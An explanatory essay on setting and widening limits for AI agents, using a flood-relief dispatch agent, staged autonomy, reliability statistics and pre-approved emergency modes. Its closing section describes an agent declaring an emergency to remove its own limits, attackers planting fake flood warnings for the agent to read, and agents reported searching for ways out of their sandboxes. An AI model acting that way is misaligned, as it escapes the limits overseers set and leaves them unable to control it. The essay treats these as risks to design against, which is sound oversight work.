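The service can compare the two settings by weighing wrong reroutes against lost time. If the coordinator reviews everything in order, the 120 proposals from the first three hours will wait a total of 420 hours, about 400 of which delay correct reroutes. The looser setting avoids nearly all this waiting, but it lets 96 reroutes through unreviewed, of which about 4.8 are wrong.

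400 hours ÷ 4.8 wrong reroutes ≈ 83 hours

Even if the coordinator would have caught every mistake, the looser setting does less harm unless one wrong reroute does at least as much harm as 83 hours of delay to trucks that needed a new route. A wrong reroute that delays a water truck by 40 minutes does far less harm than that, but one that sends a truck into deep water does far more.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the 32 reroutes are small and reversible. Ordinary software can check some signs, such as the length of the detour, the cargo, and whether another truck has used the road in the last half hour. If the agent labels its own proposals, the label is a soft limit. If one in 100 "small" reroutes were actually serious, a serious one would go out unreviewed about every three hours.

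The error rate matters too, and the service probably measured it on dry roads. If it were 30% instead of 5%, the looser setting would let through almost ten wrong reroutes an hour. The break-even point would fall from 83 hours of delay to about ten, because there would be more wrong reroutes and the queue would delay fewer correct ones.

Errors in a flood are also likely to occur together. All the proposals use the same map, so if it shows a collapsed bridge as open, it could misdirect every truck in the area. The service could add a hard limit that allows only one truck onto a bridge until the driver confirms that the bridge is passable. Drivers can also report other errors, such as a wrong turn, within minutes if their radios work.

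How much harm a delay does depends on the cargo. A village with two days of bottled water can wait seven hours, but a patient who has run out of insulin may not be able to. If most trucks carry supplies that can wait, the service has less reason to accept the mistakes that come from skipping review.

The operator has options besides these two settings. Four coordinators could review 48 proposals an hour, which would clear the queue without giving the agent any new freedom. A single coordinator could take the eight serious proposals first and let old ones expire. She would have time for only four of the other 32 each hour, so most of the small reroutes would never happen, but no urgent decision would wait behind a trivial one. An operator should rule out these remedies before concluding that the crisis requires a more autonomous agent.

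### The argument for tighter limits

One view is that an agent should have less freedom in a crisis than on an ordinary day, because its mistakes fall on people who are already in danger and cannot easily protect themselves. Writing about mental health care, van der Boor and van der Boor note that people in acute distress have little power to refuse or contest the use of AI in their care because they depend on those who help them.

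The next premise is that nobody knows how often the agent will be wrong, because the flood has taken it outside the conditions in which its operator tested it. Human supervision is also weaker. Van der Boor and van der Boor cite research in which automation bias made clinicians 26% more likely to follow wrong computer advice, and the effect grows with workload, time pressure and inexperience. If each mistake does more harm, happens more often and is less likely to be caught, the operator should give the agent fewer chances to make one.

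The argument for fixed limits compares the agent in a crisis with the same agent on a normal day. For people waiting for water in a flood, the relevant comparison is with what will happen if the agent does nothing, since delay harms the same vulnerable people as error does. The coordinator who takes over has the same outdated map as the agent and no more experience of this flood.

Weak supervision also counts against the common practice of tightening limits by requiring more approvals. Sending every decision to an exhausted coordinator adds delay and may add little safety, especially once approval fatigue sets in. Weak supervision is a stronger reason to narrow what the agent can do. If the service removes the agent's ability to send trucks onto unlisted bridges, that limit holds however tired the staff are.

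### The argument for looser limits

The opposite view is that a fixed limit becomes too strict when a crisis makes waiting more dangerous. On an ordinary day, a two-hour check barely affects the relief service, so whoever set it had no reason to make it shorter. In a flood, someone may die because of the same two-hour delay.

This reasoning also assumes that the agent's action would do more good than harm. Delay can be deadly even when the agent's action wouldn't help, and the evidence that it would do more good than harm is thin. Dcruz and colleagues measured how well software labelled old images, a quarter of the International Rescue Committee's early answers were inadequate, and none of the humanitarian pilots described here reports that lives were saved or aid arrived sooner. People also tend to find a promise of speed most persuasive when they have the least time to examine it.

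Someone has to decide whether the crisis is serious enough to loosen the limits, and that person is under the same pressure as everyone else. If declaring an emergency gives an agent more power, an attacker has a reason to fake one. Operators may therefore prefer to set the conditions for emergency access in advance rather than decide during the crisis.

The case for looser limits is strongest when the action is narrow, its operator has tested it for that kind of crisis, and waiting is certain to make it useless. Earthquake alarms meet these conditions. Shaking may begin only seconds after detection, so software has to send the warning without human approval. The software can only send warnings, and a false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed earthquake. An agent that can redirect every truck in a county could do much more harm.

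### Should full autonomy be ruled out?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and that the risks to safety are the most worrying. On this view, developers should not build agents that operate entirely without human control, and that limit would hold even in a disaster where such agents might seem useful.

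SAPEA gives a further reason that would apply even to a very accurate agent. Many crisis decisions trade one group's interests or rights against another's. The values involved are hard to express in software, an AI system cannot take part in democratic debate about them, and its mandate to decide is doubtful. SAPEA therefore discusses a "moral operational design domain", which extends the usual description of what a system can do to include what it ought to do. The relief agent might be able to calculate which of two villages should go without water tonight, but its operator should leave that choice to a person who can be held accountable for it.

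A ban on full autonomy would settle few practical disputes, because hardly any of them are about full autonomy. The 32 small reroutes proceed without approval, but people set the boundary, and the coordinator can watch the trucks and stop them. SAPEA calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop". Someone who accepts everything Mitchell and colleagues say about full autonomy could still support this arrangement, or could reject it because one coordinator cannot really watch 32 reroutes an hour.

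SAPEA reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions for high-risk tasks, even when time is critical. But the oversight the article requires does not have to mean approving each action in advance. The Act's high-risk list includes software that dispatches ambulances, but it includes a general flood-warning tool only if the tool directly affects dispatch. SAPEA adds that the Act does not cover systems a member state uses for military or national security purposes, so it might not apply to the response to a terrorist or chemical attack.

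A ban on AI agents acting when no person can intervene is hardest to justify when contact is lost. Suppose a drone is carrying insulin to a cut-off village when the network fails. Under the ban, it has to land or turn back, and the patient goes without. Its operator could instead decide before take-off that the drone may complete a delivery already in progress, on the approved route, for up to 20 minutes without contact. A person would then have made that decision and accepted responsibility for it, but nobody could call the drone back if the landing site had filled with people since take-off.

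## How limits are widened, by evidence and in an emergency

Operators can widen an agent's limits over weeks or months as they collect evidence that it uses its freedom well. In an emergency they have no time to collect evidence, so the most they can safely do is switch on wider limits that they tested and approved earlier.

### The stages of slow widening

Suppose a refund agent has worked for a year under a rule that a person must approve any refund above $100, and the company wants to raise the limit to $250. A careful company would put the change through a series of stages, each closer to real work and riskier than the last, rather than simply change the number.

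| Stage | What the refund agent does | Evidence that opens the next stage | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Handles invented complaints with known answers | It is right often enough, and refuses when it should | How it copes with real customers |
| Replay | Handles last year's complaints, with no effect | Its decisions are at least as good as the staff's were | Whether it benefited from facts that staff learned only later |
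| Shadow running | Handles today's complaints, while staff make the real decisions | It agrees with staff for several weeks, or staff accept that it was right | How customers respond to its decisions |
| Limited live use | Pays one in 20 of the refunds between $100 and $250 by itself | Wrong payments are rare and the company recovers them | Very rare failures |
| Wider use | Pays all refunds up to $250 by itself | None, but monitoring continues | What happens when conditions change |

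Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) arrange similar stages as a ladder in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that diagnose and repair faults in online services. Their main rule is that claims about a system should not go beyond what the highest stage it has completed can support.

The evidence a benchmark provides depends on what it scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents named the correct failing service in 76% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. Based on the first score alone, an agent could seem ready to repair faults even though it would often leave some of the causes in place.

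Shadow running is the first stage that uses live cases. The agent gets real inputs, but the software blocks any change it tries to make. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), this can reveal how often real inputs differ from the test data and whether the agent leaks private information in ordinary work. The refund staff should decide each case before they see the agent's answer. Otherwise, automation bias could inflate the agreement the company is trying to measure.

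*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shadow running is passive, whereas a live trial sends some real users through the new system. For example, only a live trial could show that customers have noticed the agent accepts any photograph of a broken lamp. The same work advises against full use until the operator has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the previous system.

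Few agents have reached this stage. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes. The evidence for one of those two came from a user study, and for the other from interactive test environments. Neither had a controlled comparison showing that it improved results in live operation, so the survey offers almost no evidence on how agents perform after the last gate.

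An operator can also widen access by admitting more users, tools or systems. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) did this with coding agents, according to IMDA. In the first phase, from October 2025, only GovTech employees could use the agents, only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging, tested a controlled way of connecting to approved tools, and found practical faults, such as network settings that did not work. It then began a second phase, which will admit developers in other government agencies and later outside contractors. IMDA gives no incident figures for either phase.

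At the software company Zup, each developer decides when to give the coding agent more autonomy. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes an approval mode, in which developers confirm every file change and command, and an autonomous mode with few interruptions. New users start in approval mode and switch as they come to trust the agent. This is convenient, but they may trust it before there is enough evidence that it is reliable.

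### How much evidence is enough

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt. An operator that wants to leave the agent alone needs to know how often it succeeds every time. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of k runs succeed is:

pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will get through eight runs without a failure only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

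| Success rate per run | All of 8 runs succeed | All of 100 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts this measure with a more lenient one, success in at least one of k attempts. Current models can score very differently on the two. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task all three times. Occasional success is useful when a person can pick the best of several drafts, but it is little help with refunds, because the first attempt already transfers the money.

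Repeated runs also distinguish between agents with the same average score. Suppose one agent fails at random on 5% of its runs, while another always fails on the same 5% of tasks and never on the rest. Both score 95%, but the second agent succeeds eight times out of eight on 95% of tasks, and its operator can identify the tasks it fails and give them to staff.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Their reliability score combines consistency between runs, resistance to small changes such as a reworded request, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. They leave harmful violations out of the score and treat them as a separate hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes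 a catastrophe 1% of the time would otherwise get a good average.

For rare failures, the operator needs to know what a clean record proves. If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

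After 300 runs with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%. A developer who has watched 50 commands run without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 6%.

If the refund company handles 400 refunds a day between $100 and $250, a live trial on one in 20 would produce 300 decisions in 15 days. That is a reasonable time to spend ruling out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out one above 0.1% would take 150 days.

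Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that conditions in use are like those of the test. Summer Yue's agent could have failed on her much larger real inbox no matter how many times it had succeeded on her small test inbox.

### What closes a gate again

The 300 clean refunds are evidence about the model that issued them. If the vendor replaces that model, the company has a new agent with no track record, even if the product's name and price stay the same. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review, along with modified tools, a changed business context, worse performance and new legal requirements.

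Zhao and colleagues treat every promotion as reversible. They propose that operators track how often people overrule the agent, how often they have to undo its work, and how often it meets cases outside its approved range. If unsupported actions become more common, or the monitoring data changes, the agent returns to shadow running until it has passed replay and limited live use again. Zheng and colleagues write that ExxonMobil could also move its drilling-data agent back from supervised repairs to giving advice if operating conditions changed.

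Repeating every stage after every change would be slow. If the vendor releases a new model every two months, a 15-day trial would take up a quarter of the time before the next release. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model. But it also warns that small changes can have large effects in a complex system, so the operator may put a change in the wrong category. A quicker safeguard is to store the cases from earlier stages, especially the failures, and replay them after every change, however small. The operator can then run the live trial only for new models and for changes that alter the results of the replay.

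### A staged proposal for crisis mapping

After a flood or earthquake, emergency services use satellite images to find damaged areas and decide where to send rescue teams and aid. In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) propose a way for AI agents to earn a larger role in this work. They argue that a confident but wrong map does more harm than a late map or a refusal to make one.

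They first examined 12 published studies that test agents on satellite images and other map data. Only one study repeated its runs, three included questions that the data could not answer, and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. In one study, an agent system completed 79.7% of its tasks, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. In a benchmark built from 45 disasters, the gap between a reference solution and the best of five agents was 7 percentage points on tasks with two or three steps and 56 points on tasks with 11 or more.

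An accurate agent did not always admit when it had no answer. On one benchmark, the model that solved the most answerable tasks (55%) recognised only 17% of the impossible ones. Another model recognised 90% of the impossible tasks but refused roughly 23% of those it could have answered. A mapping service therefore has to measure both kinds of mistake, since an agent that refused every task would score perfectly on the impossible ones.

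Angelidis and colleagues adapt the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and require evidence for each. As in that essay, the "operator" is the person using the agent.

| User's role | What the agent does | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds images and looks up facts | It reports when no suitable image exists |
| Collaborator | Drafts a flood map that an analyst edits | The map is accurate and marks uncertain areas |
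| Consultant | Carries out several steps, with checkpoints | It succeeds in all of k runs on past disasters and refuses when it should |
| Approver | Prepares a finished map for approval | It agrees with analysts in shadow running, and they can reproduce its evidence |
| Observer | Acts without approval | It has passed the earlier gates, and the task is one where errors do little harm |

The agent moves up one role at a time by passing the gates of a separate "readiness protocol", and moves down if it fails.

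| Stage | Setting | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some of them impossible, each run five times | Consistent success, and enough correct refusals |
| Replay | Past emergencies, compared with the maps that analysts delivered | Results within the service's normal quality limits |
| Shadow running | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts across different types of disaster |
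| Supervised use | The agent's maps go through normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| Conditional autonomy | Minor tasks only, such as screening out cloudy images | None; any drift in performance ends the permission |

To estimate the chance of success in all of k runs, the protocol uses the number of ways to choose k runs from the c correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

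C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent gets a task right in nine of ten runs, its estimated chance of five successes out of five is 50%, because 126 of the 252 ways to choose five of those ten runs exclude the one failure.

In the replay stage, an emergency service can test an agent on real past disasters without endangering anyone, because public archives already hold the dated requests, the images available at the time and the finished maps. However, the model may have seen those maps in training. The service could check for this by comparing the agent's results on disasters from before and after the model's training data ends.

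This is a proposal, and it leaves the thresholds to each emergency service. Angelidis and colleagues know of no published replay or shadow-running study of such an agent. They conclude that current evidence justifies only the two lowest roles, in which the agent assists an analyst. Even that is generous under their own rules, since no agent has formally passed the first gate. They took their figures from the original studies and ran no new tests, and the newest models covered are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Later models may do better, but how consistent or candid they are will be unknown until benchmarks measure those qualities.

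The protocol also cannot show that serious errors are very rare. A service that maps 60 disasters a year would need five years to collect 300 cases, and developers would replace the model several times before then. Passing the gates would show only that the agent does not fail often, so the service would still need its analysts' quality control for the remaining failures.

### Emergency modes approved in advance

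A relief service cannot run a month of trials while a river is rising. It can, however, do the work beforehand. An emergency mode is a wider set of limits that the operator has written, tested and approved on an ordinary day and then left switched off. For the flooded county, it might read:

```
MODE flood
  opens when   the river gauge is above 6 metres
               and the duty commander confirms
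  deputy       may confirm if the commander does not answer in 15 minutes
  adds         unlisted roads that a driver has checked in the last 30 minutes
               boat hire up to $5,000 a day without the two-hour wait
  keeps        every other limit
  expires      after 12 hours, unless a second person renews it
  review       within 3 days of closing
```

The harness reads the mode and applies the matching rules, so it still enforces hard limits in an emergency. The mode adds only the two permissions the service expects to need. This is safer than a general override, which would remove useful limits along with the obstructive ones.

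The service can test the mode by replaying past floods and holding drills. During minor floods it can also run the mode in shadow, recording what the agent would have done with the wider limits. These tests don't prepare the service for a crisis nobody imagined. If an earthquake destroys the depot, flood mode may be useless, and people will have to act without the agent or direct it, approving each step.

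### Lessons from hospital records

Hospitals have a similar problem with patients' records. A doctor can normally open only the records of her own patients, but she may have to treat an unconscious stranger whose allergies she doesn't know. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "break-glass" access. Once the doctor confirms the emergency and gives a reason, the system opens the record immediately and logs what she does. Someone checks afterwards whether the access was justified.

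This design accepts some misuse to avoid deadly delays. A curious employee can claim an emergency to read a neighbour's file, and a later review can't undo that. Review works mainly as a deterrent, so its effect depends on how many cases the hospital can check. Suppose staff use the override 200 times a day and a privacy officer can examine 20 of those cases. Someone who misuses it once has a 90% chance of escaping review. If the ordinary permissions are too narrow, staff will also need the override for routine work, and misuse will be harder to find among the legitimate cases. Frequent emergency access is therefore a reason to correct the ordinary permissions.

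Logging, expiry and later review transfer to AI agents, but deterrence does not. A doctor who abuses the override can lose her job and licence, whereas an agent has neither. The review therefore has to hold a person responsible, which is another reason for a named person to turn on the emergency mode. An agent could also read thousands of records in the time a doctor needs for one, so its emergency access should cover only the patient or task in question, with a cap on the number of records.

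The log records what the agent did but may omit the people it failed. The opinion piece *AI can bring efficiency to aid delivery* (Kapila, 2026) describes two refugees in Bangladesh. Razia regained her place on a food register within a day, after a chatbot passed her case to a human decision maker. Azmat lost his aid because he could not update his biometric data, and he could not reach a person. A review of the relief service's flood mode should therefore also cover complaints and places that no truck reached.

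### Triggers tied to outside measurements

Some aid programmes release money when a forecast crosses a threshold agreed in advance. Kapila mentions a case in Bangladesh where flood predictions triggered cash payments to households before the water arrived. He also writes that the emergency mechanisms of the United Nations, the World Bank and the Red Cross and Red Crescent now start faster when certain thresholds are crossed. He considers such early action the strongest use of AI in aid, although he says it receives less than 0.5% of funding. He gives no figures for how often these triggers release money for disasters that never happen.

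False triggers can be common even when the forecast is good, because disasters are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe flood occurs in 10 of every 100 rainy seasons. A forecast predicts eight of them but also gives a false alarm in nine of the other 90 seasons. The service could require a river gauge to confirm the forecast. Assume the gauge passes its threshold in 90% of severe floods and 5% of other seasons, independently of the forecast.

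| | Forecast alone | Forecast and gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Severe floods that open the mode | 8 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| False openings in 100 seasons | 9 | 0.45 |
| Chance that an opening is justified | 47% | 94% |

How certain the service needs to be depends on what the trigger releases. If opening the mode in a real flood does an amount of good B, and opening it by mistake does an amount of harm H, it is worth opening when the chance of a real flood is above:

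H ÷ (H + B)

A mistaken cash payment wastes part of the budget, but the money still reaches poor households. If its harm is a quarter of the good that a timely payment does, the threshold is 20%, and the forecast alone is enough. If an agent is mistakenly allowed to send trucks down unlisted roads, the harm might be four times the good that this permission does in a flood. The threshold is then 80%, so the service should wait for the gauge. Waiting keeps the mode closed in nearly three out of ten severe floods and delays its opening in the others. The commander therefore needs a way to open it by hand when other evidence is clear but the gauge reading is not.

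Heavy rain affects both the forecast and the gauge, so they are not fully independent and the real improvement would be smaller. Instruments also fail. Kapila notes that aid cuts have hit long-standing monitoring of food and health first. If the software treats a missing reading as normal, the mode will stay closed when a flood sweeps the gauge away. The software should instead alert a person when the readings stop.

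### Passing authority to a deputy

The flood may also cut off the commander, so the service should name at least two deputies in advance and set the order in which they take over. The deputies should also take part in the drills, because one who first reads about flood mode during a flood will probably either refuse or approve every request.

A wait longer than 15 minutes would leave trucks idle, while a shorter one would let a deputy act when the commander is only on another call, and the two could give conflicting orders. An attacker who had already stolen a deputy's account could also gain authority by blocking the commander's phone. The service can reduce this risk by having deputies confirm over a separate channel, such as a radio, and by letting them activate the prepared mode but not change it.

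### Objections to temporary powers

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Once trucks have used unlisted roads for a week, the old rule will look like needless paperwork, and nobody wants to be blamed for restoring it. Automatic expiry helps because someone must then decide to keep the mode open, and requiring a second person to renew it prevents the commander from extending it out of habit. The service should also limit the number of renewals. If flood mode is open for three months of the year, it has become the ordinary limit and should go through the same gates as any other permanent change.

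Expiry can also do harm, for example if the 12 hours run out when a truck is halfway along a farm track. The rules should either let the driver finish the trip or specify a safe fallback for each stage, while stopping the agent from starting another trip.

A harder objection is that rare events provide very little evidence. If the agent handles three floods in flood mode without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 63% per flood. Ten floods without a serious error would only lower it to 26%. Each flood involves hundreds of routes, but they aren't independent tests because they share one map and one river. Replays and drills add some evidence, but only about the floods their designers thought of.

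The operator therefore can't use evidence to widen an emergency mode's permissions as it can with an everyday refund limit. It has to make the mode narrow enough that the service could accept the damage even if the agent made serious mistakes. The $5,000 cap on boat hire meets this test however often the agent makes mistakes. Permission to use unlisted roads meets it only because a driver has checked the road and can refuse to continue. If a proposed power has no such cap or check, the operator should leave it with people during the emergency.

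An attacker who sends a false flood report should achieve little if opening the emergency mode requires both a gauge reading and a commander's approval. But an attacker can wait for a real flood, when the mode opens properly and the staff are too busy to notice anything odd. No trigger protects against this, so the caps and the limits that still apply in this mode have to work as well as they do on an ordinary day.

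### Why the agent should not declare the emergency

The agent may be the first to see signs of a flood. It should report them and request emergency mode, but it should not be able to turn the mode on itself. If it could, every hard limit that the mode relaxes would become a soft one, because it would depend on the model's judgement that an emergency existed. An attacker could then get those limits relaxed just by planting a convincing flood warning in a message that the agent reads.

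This could go wrong even without an attacker, because an agent that cannot finish its task within the ordinary limits could declare an emergency to remove them. OpenAI's agents searched for ways out of their sandboxes when their tasks seemed impossible, and declaring an emergency would have been easier. An agent could also remove the limits by mistake. If faulty data made it believe that half the county was under water, it would both plan the wrong routes and give itself permission to use them.

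The separation has to cover the evidence for an emergency too. An agent that can edit the gauge readings, or that writes the only report the commander sees, can in effect declare the emergency itself, because it controls what she sees. The harness should read the gauge directly and show her the reading alongside the agent's request.

This rule causes a problem when communications fail. If the network goes down before anyone opens flood mode, the agent keeps its ordinary limits, and the only dry road into a village stays forbidden. Loss of contact should not open the mode by itself, because an attacker could then widen the agent's powers by jamming the network. The service can instead give each driver a way, such as a physical key, to open a more limited version of the mode for one truck. The driver can see the water and is accountable for the decision.

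A delivery drone has nobody on board who can widen its limits, so without contact it can exceed them only if its operator gave permission before take-off. If a flood starts after take-off and nobody can contact the drone, it has to follow its ordinary fallback and turn back, even when completing the delivery would have saved a life. An operator that adopts this rule accepts that loss in exchange for limits that a mistaken or manipulated agent cannot switch off.
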